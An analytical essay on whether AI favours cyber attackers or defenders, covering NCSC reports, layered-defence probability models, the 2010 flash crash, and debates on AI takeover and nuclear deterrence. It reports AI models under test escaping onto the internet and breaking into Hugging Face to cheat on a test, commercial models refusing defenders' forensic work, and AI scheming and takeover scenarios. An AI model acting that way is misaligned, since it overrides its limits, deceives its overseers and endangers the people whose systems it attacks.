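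But the model covers only defences that recognize a particular program. If an account requires a physical security key as well as a password, a stolen password alone won't open it, however often attackers rewrite their software. Anthropic also claims only that attackers can now, "at least in theory", get past detection faster than defenders can update it.

### Faster and cheaper, but not new

On 24 November 2026 the UK's NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers' AI agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. But the agency said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. An attacker might now take minutes to find a forgotten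 key that would otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. In maneuver warfare terms, AI had made attackers better at finding gaps (weak points), but they were not yet breaking through surfaces (strong points).

Three weeks earlier, the agency's head, Richard Horne, had described a surge in newly discovered flaws. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Experts had not yet seen attackers exploit flaws at a matching rate. The two announcements are consistent if attackers had enough old, neglected weaknesses to exploit and little need for new ones.

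The time defenders have may shrink. CyberScoop reports that one group in Anthropic's study used AI to find more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in one month. On 1 December the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved the hardest simulated network built by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency advises organizations to connect fewer systems to the internet and repair flaws within hours. An organization that now takes a month to repair a flaw would have to work more than a hundred times faster.

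### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its AI models could attack computer systems, the models broke into another company's systems without a person choosing the target. By OpenAI's account, they got onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw and looked for the answers to the test. They guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might have the answers, and broke into its live systems.

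Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, reviews the two companies' accounts and treats the details as preliminary because the companies had not finished investigating. The intrusion involved many thousands of separate actions. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 events, and reported that this took hours instead of days. Commercial AI models had refused to analyse the attack material because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the team switched to GLM 5.2, which it could run on its own machines. Safeguards against attackers had therefore hindered the defenders, though only one company has reported this.

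Siddik concludes that the incident does not establish a measured advantage for attack or defence. Nobody timed people doing the same investigation without AI, and researchers have no common measure for the speed of attackers and defenders. A three-hour breach can't be fairly compared with a 32-day repair, because the figures come from different organizations and the repair may have been to something nobody was attacking. A fair test would set attackers against defenders on the same network, with and without AI, and count how often the defenders contained the intrusion before it did serious harm.

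Without such tests, experts disagree. In September 2025, the think tank CNAS judged that AI had so far helped defenders on balance. David Chismon, a technical chief at the NCSC, recently said AI would probably help attackers more in the short term, because automated defences were not yet reliable enough. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* also predicts that attackers will benefit first, but that the lasting advantage will go to defenders, who are getting better at detecting intruders.

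The incident involved an attacker more like the one Karnofsky and others feared than the criminal cases did, because the models chose a real target themselves. But they did so to cheat on a test, and neither company's account suggests a wider plan.

### Finding the weakness first

Defenders can use the same abilities to find a weakness before an attacker does. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, so halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, would reduce an attacker's work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. The model worked with one researcher for 60 hours, and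 the work cost about $100,000.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. They could respond so quickly because nobody had deployed it. If millions of devices had relied on HAWK, their owners would have had to agree on a replacement and install it everywhere, which could have taken years. The reviewers were probably not working on HAWK full time, which makes the gap between 60 hours and two years less striking. We also can't tell from one success how often such searches fail.

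UK government teams recently used advanced AI models to examine their own live services and recorded 407 findings, some of them critical. But people still have to make the repairs, and the NCSC has told organizations to prepare for a "patch wave" of urgent updates, as The Record reports.

Repairs are slow partly because defenders have to keep their systems running. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) gives the example of a faulty security update that grounded airlines in 2024. But an attacker whose program crashes can usually try again. If an IT department can safely install 50 fixes a month and AI raises the number it needs from 40 a month to 200, its backlog will grow by 150 a month. Each published fix also gives attackers a clue to the flaw, which is still present in systems that haven't installed the fix.

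### Automated attacks are decades old

Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, thinks people exaggerate how new machine-speed attacks are. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), he points out that in 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself between computers, infected a tenth of the internet within a day. In 2003 another worm, SQL Slammer, doubled the number of machines it had infected every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected machine becomes more than 65,000 in a little over two minutes. AI models are slow by comparison. Hutchins estimates that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of computers in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello".

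He concludes that defenders should prevent attacks instead of trying to react faster than the attacker. Two earlier worms support his conclusion. Six months before Slammer appeared, Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it used, and the fix for WannaCry's flaw came out two months before that worm. Computers with the fix were safe from that route of attack, however fast the worm spread. No human response during Slammer's first ten minutes could have helped the computers without it.

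But a worm of this kind tries the same few weaknesses everywhere, while an AI agent can explore a network and try something else. Suppose there are 50 common weaknesses, and an organization is equally likely to have fixed each one, independently of the others.

| Chance that each weakness is closed | Safe from a worm that tries one | Safe from an attacker that tries all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 8% |
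| 99% | 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 95% |

Prevention still works against an attacker who adapts, but it has to be far more thorough. Adaptation also makes some emergency measures less reliable. Hutchins stopped the WannaCry ransomware by activating a kill switch in its code, and the copies already in circulation could not rewrite themselves to remove it. The Russian-speaking group's AI agents might have removed such a switch, since they rebuilt any program that could no longer run undetected. Lohn sees a similar threat to layered defences, according to CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025).

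Hutchins also wrote, in a piece published on 3 September 2026, that most criminals had not adopted generative AI, "at least not yet". The NCSC dates the rise in AI-assisted attacks from that month. His advice on prevention has held up better, since the NCSC gives much the same advice.

### Why attackers often go slowly

An intruder who makes thousands of requests a minute is easy to tell apart from an office worker. Lohn notes that attackers therefore do some things slowly on purpose, and may have to stay below a certain speed to avoid setting off alarms. Faster AI alone can't remove this limit. The NCSC found the attacks of autumn 2026 "noisy" and easy to detect, but warned that later tools might do more to hide.

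How much haste hurts an attacker depends on the attacker's goal. Suppose an intrusion takes 100 actions. At one action an hour, it lasts about four days, and if each action has a 0.1 percent chance of exposing the intruder, the chance of discovery is about 10 percent. At one action a second, it lasts under two minutes, but if each action then has a 2 percent chance of exposing the intruder, the chance of discovery is 87 percent. A thief who only needs to copy a file should still choose the faster option, because nobody can respond in two minutes, but a spy who wants to read the victim's email for a year should choose the slower one.

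An AI attacker secretly building up its strength would be in the spy's position. It might think very fast but still have to act at the pace of the people around it.

Long preparation is common even without this restraint. Attackers must learn how a network works before they can do much with it, and Lohn thinks this may be why states gain access to each other's infrastructure during peacetime. Some analysts have suggested that Russia's cyberattacks had limited effect in Ukraine in 2022 because its hackers had too little time to prepare. AI could shorten this preparation from months to days or weeks, which would give defenders less warning. However, as Amdahl's law implies, a campaign will still be slow if any necessary step remains slow.

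### A breached network is not a defeated society

The NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026. Horne believed that states were behind about three quarters of them, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. None brought the country to a halt. Many intruders don't want that, since spies need their targets to keep working and extortionists need victims who can pay. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC considers AI unlikely to change such goals.

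Defenders have also limited what an intruder can do. Lohn's examples include keeping backups, paper ballots and manual controls, and not connecting nuclear weapons to the open internet. Most cyberattacks have had small, reversible effects, although NotPetya caused billions of dollars in losses. Lohn warns against assuming that the effects will stay small, because the most capable states have been at relative peace with one another. An AI attacker that did not need a working society would have less reason for restraint.

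To disable a society, an attacker would have to damage organizations faster than people could restore them. If it disables 50 a day and each takes five days to repair, about 250 will be out of action at any time. Keeping 10,000 out of action would take 2,000 successful attacks a day. AI might make that many attacks possible, but far fewer could overwhelm repair crews. If 200 crews each need five days per organization, they can restore only 40 a day, so with 50 successful attacks a day, the number of disabled organizations would grow by ten daily.

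Theft is harder to reverse because restoring a backup does not remove the thief's copy. One criminal group in Anthropic's study took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. The provider could replace the cards but could not make the rest of the data secret again. An AI attacker might steal designs, money or access that would help it later, even if the victim was working normally the next morning.

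Recovery could also become harder as organizations rely more on AI. A hospital can keep treating patients during an outage if it can fall back on paper records and experienced staff. Lohn worries that people will lose the skills to take over, and that designers will remove the controls, as in a self-driving car with no steering wheel.

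## Whether defenders can secure time to change the contest

Defenders change the contest when they move a conflict onto different ground, rules or means. For example, a hospital that can fall back on paper records can disconnect its computers as soon as it suspects an attack. A fast attacker wins if it finishes before defenders can make such a change, so defenders have a better chance if they complete more of their response before the attack begins.

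### Where the time goes

A defender's response time is the time needed to notice an attack, understand it, decide what to do, obtain authority and act. Suppose an intruder gets into a power company's control network. The company needs 6 hours to notice, 10 to work out what is happening, 2 to decide to disconnect some substations, 24 to get permission and 1 to disconnect them, for a total of 43 hours. If the attacker needs 12 hours to cause a blackout, it will happen long before the company can act.

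Software that cut the time needed to understand what was happening to an hour would reduce the total to 34 hours. A standing rule that let the night shift disconnect substations without asking permission would reduce it to 19. Only making both changes, which would reduce the total to 10 hours, would stop the attack. Neither change helps against a concealed build-up until somebody notices it.

Working out who is behind an attack can delay every later step of the defense. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, in which participants advised the US president during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. For example, a government might threaten China if it suspected China of the attack, but need China's help to shut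 down machines if it suspected an AI. An attacker could therefore gain time by planting false evidence, without making its own decisions any faster.

Many participants doubted that current capabilities would be enough and thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI that had spread so widely. The scenario began with the attack already widespread, so their pessimism is weak evidence about attacks that defenders catch early. But it explains why they wanted a detailed plan and more resilient infrastructure before any crisis.

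### Responses arranged in advance

Defenders can prepare some responses almost entirely before an attack, but others, such as new laws, usually have to go through all five stages while the attack is under way.

| Response | What remains to be done during the attack | How an attacker could forestall it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating a network | Notice the attack and disconnect | Finish before anyone notices, or take control of the switch |
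| Rate limits | Nothing | Find a way around the limit or change it |
| Spare systems | Switch over to them | Damage the spares beforehand |
| Standing authority | Recognize a situation that the authority covers | Make the attack look like something else |
| New laws | Draft, debate, pass and enforce them | Finish first |
| New alliances | Agree on the threat and on who does what | Finish first, or set the partners against each other |
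| Replacement technology | Design, build and install it | Finish first |

Speed alone can prevent the improvised responses in the last three rows. It works less well against the prepared ones, and hardly at all against a rate limit. Suppose a six-digit code protects a control system. A machine trying 1,000 codes a second would get through all million in about 17 minutes, but if the system accepts only five tries an hour, the same search would take about 23 years. Thinking faster would not help unless the attacker found another way in.

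Prepared responses give defenders time, as an army's reserves do, so they don't have to defeat the attacker by themselves. If a country's parliament needs 45 days to pass an emergency law, and isolation and spare systems can keep the country running for 60, parliament can pass the law in time. Without those measures, the country might keep running for only a week.

Defenders are also in a much better position if they can isolate the machines that matter than if they have to isolate everything. A company can disconnect its own network, but nobody has an easy way to shut down the whole internet. Vermeer, one of the researchers behind the RAND exercise, examined several methods, including interfering with the systems that route traffic and physically cutting key connections. All of them faced formidable technical obstacles and would severely disrupt essential services, and they probably wouldn't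 fully work because of the internet's redundancy.

### Many attempts against many layers

Computer defenders rarely rely on a single barrier, so an intruder may have to get past a password, a firewall, restricted permissions and software that looks for unusual behavior. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2025) worked out how well such layers would hold if AI allowed attackers to make a huge number of different attempts.

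Suppose there are *n* layers and an attempt has a chance *p* of getting past each one. If the layers are independent, the attempt gets past all of them with probability *p*ⁿ, and fails with probability 1 − *p*ⁿ. The chance that all of *N* independent attempts fail is (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᴺ, so the chance *L* of at least one breach is

*L* = 1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᴺ

If each of ten layers stops half of the attempts that reach it, a single attempt has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through all ten. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts will probably get through at least once.

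| Layers | Chance of passing each layer | Attempts | Chance of at least one breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 1,000 | 62% |
| 10 | 60% | 1,000 | Over 99% |
| 14 | 60% | 1,000 | 54% |
| 10 | 50% | 100,000 | Almost 100% |
| 17 | 50% | 100,000 | 53% |
| 20 | 50% | 1,000 | 0.1% |

A faster attacker might pass each layer 60 percent of the time instead of 50, because it more often gets through before anyone reacts. That small improvement makes a breach almost certain, and the defender needs about 14 layers to restore the original risk. But a hundred times as many attempts require only about seven more layers, because each extra layer halves the number that get through. Lohn concludes that a modest number of extra defences can offset an enormous increase in attacks.

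The conclusion is less favorable to defenders if only the attacker speeds up. In another of Lohn's models, the attacker can eventually get past every layer, but each one delays it and gives defenders time to find it. The chance of getting through undetected is *e* to the power −λτ*n*, where λ is the rate at which defenders detect intruders, τ is the time an attacker needs to get past one layer, and *n* is the number of layers. If λτ is 1 and there are ten layers, an attempt succeeds about once in 22,000 times. If the attacker becomes ten times faster and detection does not, λτ falls to 0.1 and the chance rises to 37 percent. The defender would then need 100 layers to restore the original odds. If detection also becomes ten times faster, ten layers restore those odds for each attempt, but the attacker can make more attempts in the same time.

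Attackers may also learn from their failures. In Lohn's extreme case, each layer stops the attacker's first attempt but not the second, so ten layers last only 20 attempts. Detection becomes essential in that case. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of exposing the attacker, the attacker has a 36 percent chance of making all 20 unnoticed.

Lohn also considers harder layers, which take an average of 20 attempts to break. With 15 such layers and the same 5 percent detection rate, the chance that any of 100,000 separate attackers gets through is under 5 percent. This assumes that defenders who catch an intruder repair every layer it has broken.

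### One flaw in every layer

The first formula assumes that attempts are independent of one another, which overstates the attacker's chances. As Lohn points out, the copies of a present-day worm usually all fail or all succeed against a given target, so a million copies may be no better than one. The formula also assumes that the layers are independent, which overstates the protection they provide. If one administrator's password opens all ten layers, an attacker who steals it can get through all of them.

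Suppose a company has 20 layers of defense and, if they were independent, an attacker making 1,000 attempts would have a 0.1 percent chance of a breach. But all 20 run on the same operating system, and there is a 5 percent chance that the attacker finds a flaw in it that opens everything. The risk is then about 5 percent, and another 20 layers on the same system would hardly reduce it. The company would do better to move a few layers to different software, or to add a control that doesn't use software, such as a hand-turned valve.

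Shared flaws are common because organizations buy from the same suppliers, such as the one that held login tokens for more than 40 companies. A fast attacker with limited time has good reason to look for such suppliers, so defenders who judge their security by the number of layers can be overconfident.

### Five seconds in Chicago

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. One market involved was E-mini futures, contracts on the S&P 500 share index that trade on CME Group's computers in Chicago. Donohue (2010), the company's chief executive, gave regulators the timings in *Statement of Craig S. Donohue*. At about 1:45:28 p.m., the price fell 12.75 points in half a second. Almost half of that drop took only 5 milliseconds, as falling prices triggered stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price reaches a certain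 level.

An automatic rule then paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, and CME Group (2010) credited the pause with bringing buyers back. Trading resumed at a slightly higher price, which then rose by about 40 points in three minutes.

CME had an interest in praising its own rule, but FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* also reports that selling pressure eased and buying increased after the pause. One large fund's automated program kept selling for more than five minutes as the market rose, so the recovery did not depend on that seller stopping. A single event can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, though the timing fits well.

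The stock market shows how traders can escape such a rule. The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in some falling shares, but Donohue believed that orders then moved to other exchanges without the same protection. More than two minutes after the futures had begun to recover, shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent. A rule for halting the whole market did not apply, because prices had fallen by just under 10 percent and the threshold at that time of day was 20 percent. In June, regulators approved five-minute pauses in the trading of large companies' shares across all the exchanges.

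Defenders could use similar rules to slow an AI attacker, for example by delaying every large transfer of money or computing power by an hour. The attacker would look for a bank or cloud provider without the rule, as sell orders went to other exchanges in 2010. It might also take over the computer that enforced the delay, which no trader could do then. The five-second pause was probably long enough for trading programs and waiting orders to restore the market, but people would need much longer to understand an unfamiliar attack.

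### Automatic defence and its mistakes

Defenders can respond in seconds if they let software act without approval. The risk depends on how often the software is wrong and how much harm its mistakes do.

Suppose a factory faces one serious attack in 1,000 days. Its software detects 99 percent of attacks but also raises a false alarm on 1 percent of ordinary days, so it causes about ten needless shutdowns for each real attack, each costing $1 million. A person who checked every alarm before a shutdown would prevent nine of the ten, but would act too late in half of the real attacks.

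| Damage from a successful attack | Expected cost with automatic shutdown | Expected cost with human approval |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $10.1 million | $3.5 million |
| $18 million | $10.2 million | $10 million |
| $100 million | $11 million | $51 million |

Human approval costs less against small attacks and automatic shutdown costs less against large ones, with the crossover at about $18 million. But a hospital could not accept ten needless shutdowns as a routine expense. An attacker who knows the rule can also trigger false alarms, just as a small raid can make an army blow up its own bridges. After a few false alarms, the staff may turn the software off.

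Defenders can avoid much of this problem by automating the steps that are easy to undo. Software could cut off a suspicious computer for ten minutes, denying the attacker that time while a person decides whether to shut down the building. This works only if the attacker has not already spread to other machines, and some harmful actions take effect too quickly to be undone. Goldstein says in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that AI systems may force people to make quick decisions in a war, and that people make more errors when they hurry.

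### Whether defences would spread too

All these examples hold the defender's technology fixed while the attacker's improves. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticized the scenario *AI 2027* for making the same assumption. In one ending of the scenario, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, an AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 with engineered diseases. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) pointed out that the scenario also expects a cure for cancer by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings.

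He estimated that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system 1.5-fold. Together these would cut it 18-fold. If each patient normally infects 15 others, each would then infect fewer than one on average, and the disease would die out. The factors are rough guesses, and multiplying them assumes that each works as well when the others are in place.

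Buterin also expected software to become much safer in the long run, because developers could use AI to find flaws before releasing it. He accepted that an attacker would have an advantage for a while if no one else had AI with a superhuman ability to find flaws. He wanted people to have their own loyal AI systems that could warn them of manipulation.

Buterin's argument requires that the leading AI does not control all the police and military forces, cannot hack everyone's defences at once, and does not persuade people that they have no need to defend themselves. He thought a high chance that an attack would partly fail might be enough to deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose, but he did not claim that people would win easily.

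Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, doubted that anyone would be able to build these defences. In the scenario, the leading AI systems use their advantage to absorb or obstruct rivals. Nobody has learned to make an AI reliably loyal, so the defenders' own AI might quietly do bad work on the tools meant to stop a takeover. Kokotajlo thought that even loyal AI systems would probably lose if they were six months behind. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the leader and at least one had a trustworthy system, but he considered this unlikely.

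Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, thought it mattered more whether people could learn to test an AI's loyalty by 2028 than whether they could build a loyal one. A disloyal AI would have to keep people from discovering such a test. Lifland thought a vastly superhuman AI could probably do this, but that having to do so might seriously constrain one only somewhat smarter than people.

The researcher Tom Davidson replied in the same discussion that a six-month lead seemed manageable if both sides needed years to build anything large. Suppose defences take two years to install and the defenders start six months after the attacker. They will finish six months before the attacker is ready if the attacker needs three years to prepare, but six months after if it needs two. So a given lead is more dangerous when the attack needs little construction.

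Kokotajlo agreed with Buterin on several points, including that more time before superhuman AI would help defenders and that a real conflict would probably be messier than the scenario. They disagree mainly about who controls the defenders' technology. Buterin's case is strong if there are several independent and trustworthy AI systems, but weak if the best systems all work for the attacker. Filters and safer software that people install before superhuman AI arrives would help either way, provided the attacker had not tampered with them.

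### Weapons that survive the first attack

Kokotajlo argued that France could protect its power grid from hacking and still lose to an AI's robot army. But France also has nuclear missiles on submarines. A country with such weapons may not need to win a war if it can threaten the attacker with more damage than victory is worth.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours that a state with better AI could escape a rival's retaliation only if it found every submarine and mobile launcher and destroyed them and the missile silos almost simultaneously, without a rehearsal. If the rival had 100 such targets and the attacker had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each, it would have only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all.

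The attacker could instead try to stop the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy thought AI-assisted cyberattacks were the most plausible way to do this, perhaps by delaying a response while the attacker searched for the remaining weapons. But some states have made arrangements in advance for authorizing retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", which may contain the prime minister's instructions to fire if the government no longer exists. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch missiles automatically if an attack destroyed its leadership. These arrangements remove the wait for permission but raise the risk of launching by mistake.

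Countries can also protect their weapons by simple means, such as decoy launchers and netting over roads, without matching the attacker's AI. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* predicts that even an early superintelligence would miss some weapons, leaving perhaps dozens of warheads. Winter-Levy and Lalwani were less confident about defense if AI progressed very rapidly. If one side improved faster than the other could adapt, the slower side's weapons might be vulnerable for a time. Better analysis of existing satellite pictures would be especially dangerous because the other side might not know about it.

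In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) thinks a large lead in AI could make a disarming attack affordable by the mid-2030s. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so adding missiles is cheaper than stopping them. If AI cut the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million each, stopping missiles would be cheaper than adding them. The side with the AI lead could also afford large fleets of radar satellites to search for submarines and launchers.

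Pimpale's argument depends on AI making weapons far cheaper to design and build, and on detection at sea working despite countermeasures. The rival would probably see thousands of satellites and interceptors going up, but it could not simply outbuild them. He thinks it would have to act early, either by slowing the leader's AI development or by negotiating limits. In this case, a slow and visible build-up could still succeed because the defender would have plenty of time but no affordable way to use it.

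### An attacker with no cities

A state fears nuclear retaliation because it could lose its people and cities. Goldstein points out that an AI might have no civilians or territory, and that its data centres may be in human cities. People might then have to kill millions of their own to strike those data centres, which makes a threat of nuclear retaliation hard to believe. An AI with copies in many countries could also survive the loss of several sites.

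But a copy of an AI cannot run without chips and electricity. As long as an AI depends on people to run power stations and make replacement parts, a nuclear war could destroy what it needs, wherever the bombs fell. The protection this dependence gives defenders would weaken as the AI acquired robots and its own power supply. It would also be of little use against an AI that expected to win without provoking a launch, for example by persuading leaders that no attack was taking place.

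Standing orders to retaliate may also be poorly suited to this enemy. A submarine commander who finds that the government has been destroyed may be unable to tell whether an AI or a foreign country did it. A commander following orders written for a foreign attack could then fire missiles at people who had done nothing.

Deterrence also requires that the AI has something to gain by not attacking. Suppose an AI expects to get half of what it wants if it stays at peace, while an attack would get it everything if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. With a 60 percent chance of success, it does better by attacking. If surviving weapons reduce that chance to 40 percent, it does better by staying at peace. But if it expects people to switch it off next month, it gets nothing from peace and does better by attacking even with a 5 percent chance of success.

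Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, or publishing a list that pairs each human city with a computing cluster that people would destroy if an AI attacked the city. Either could give an AI a reason for restraint. But a territory would also give a hostile AI the secure base that Karnofsky feared it would try to acquire in secret.
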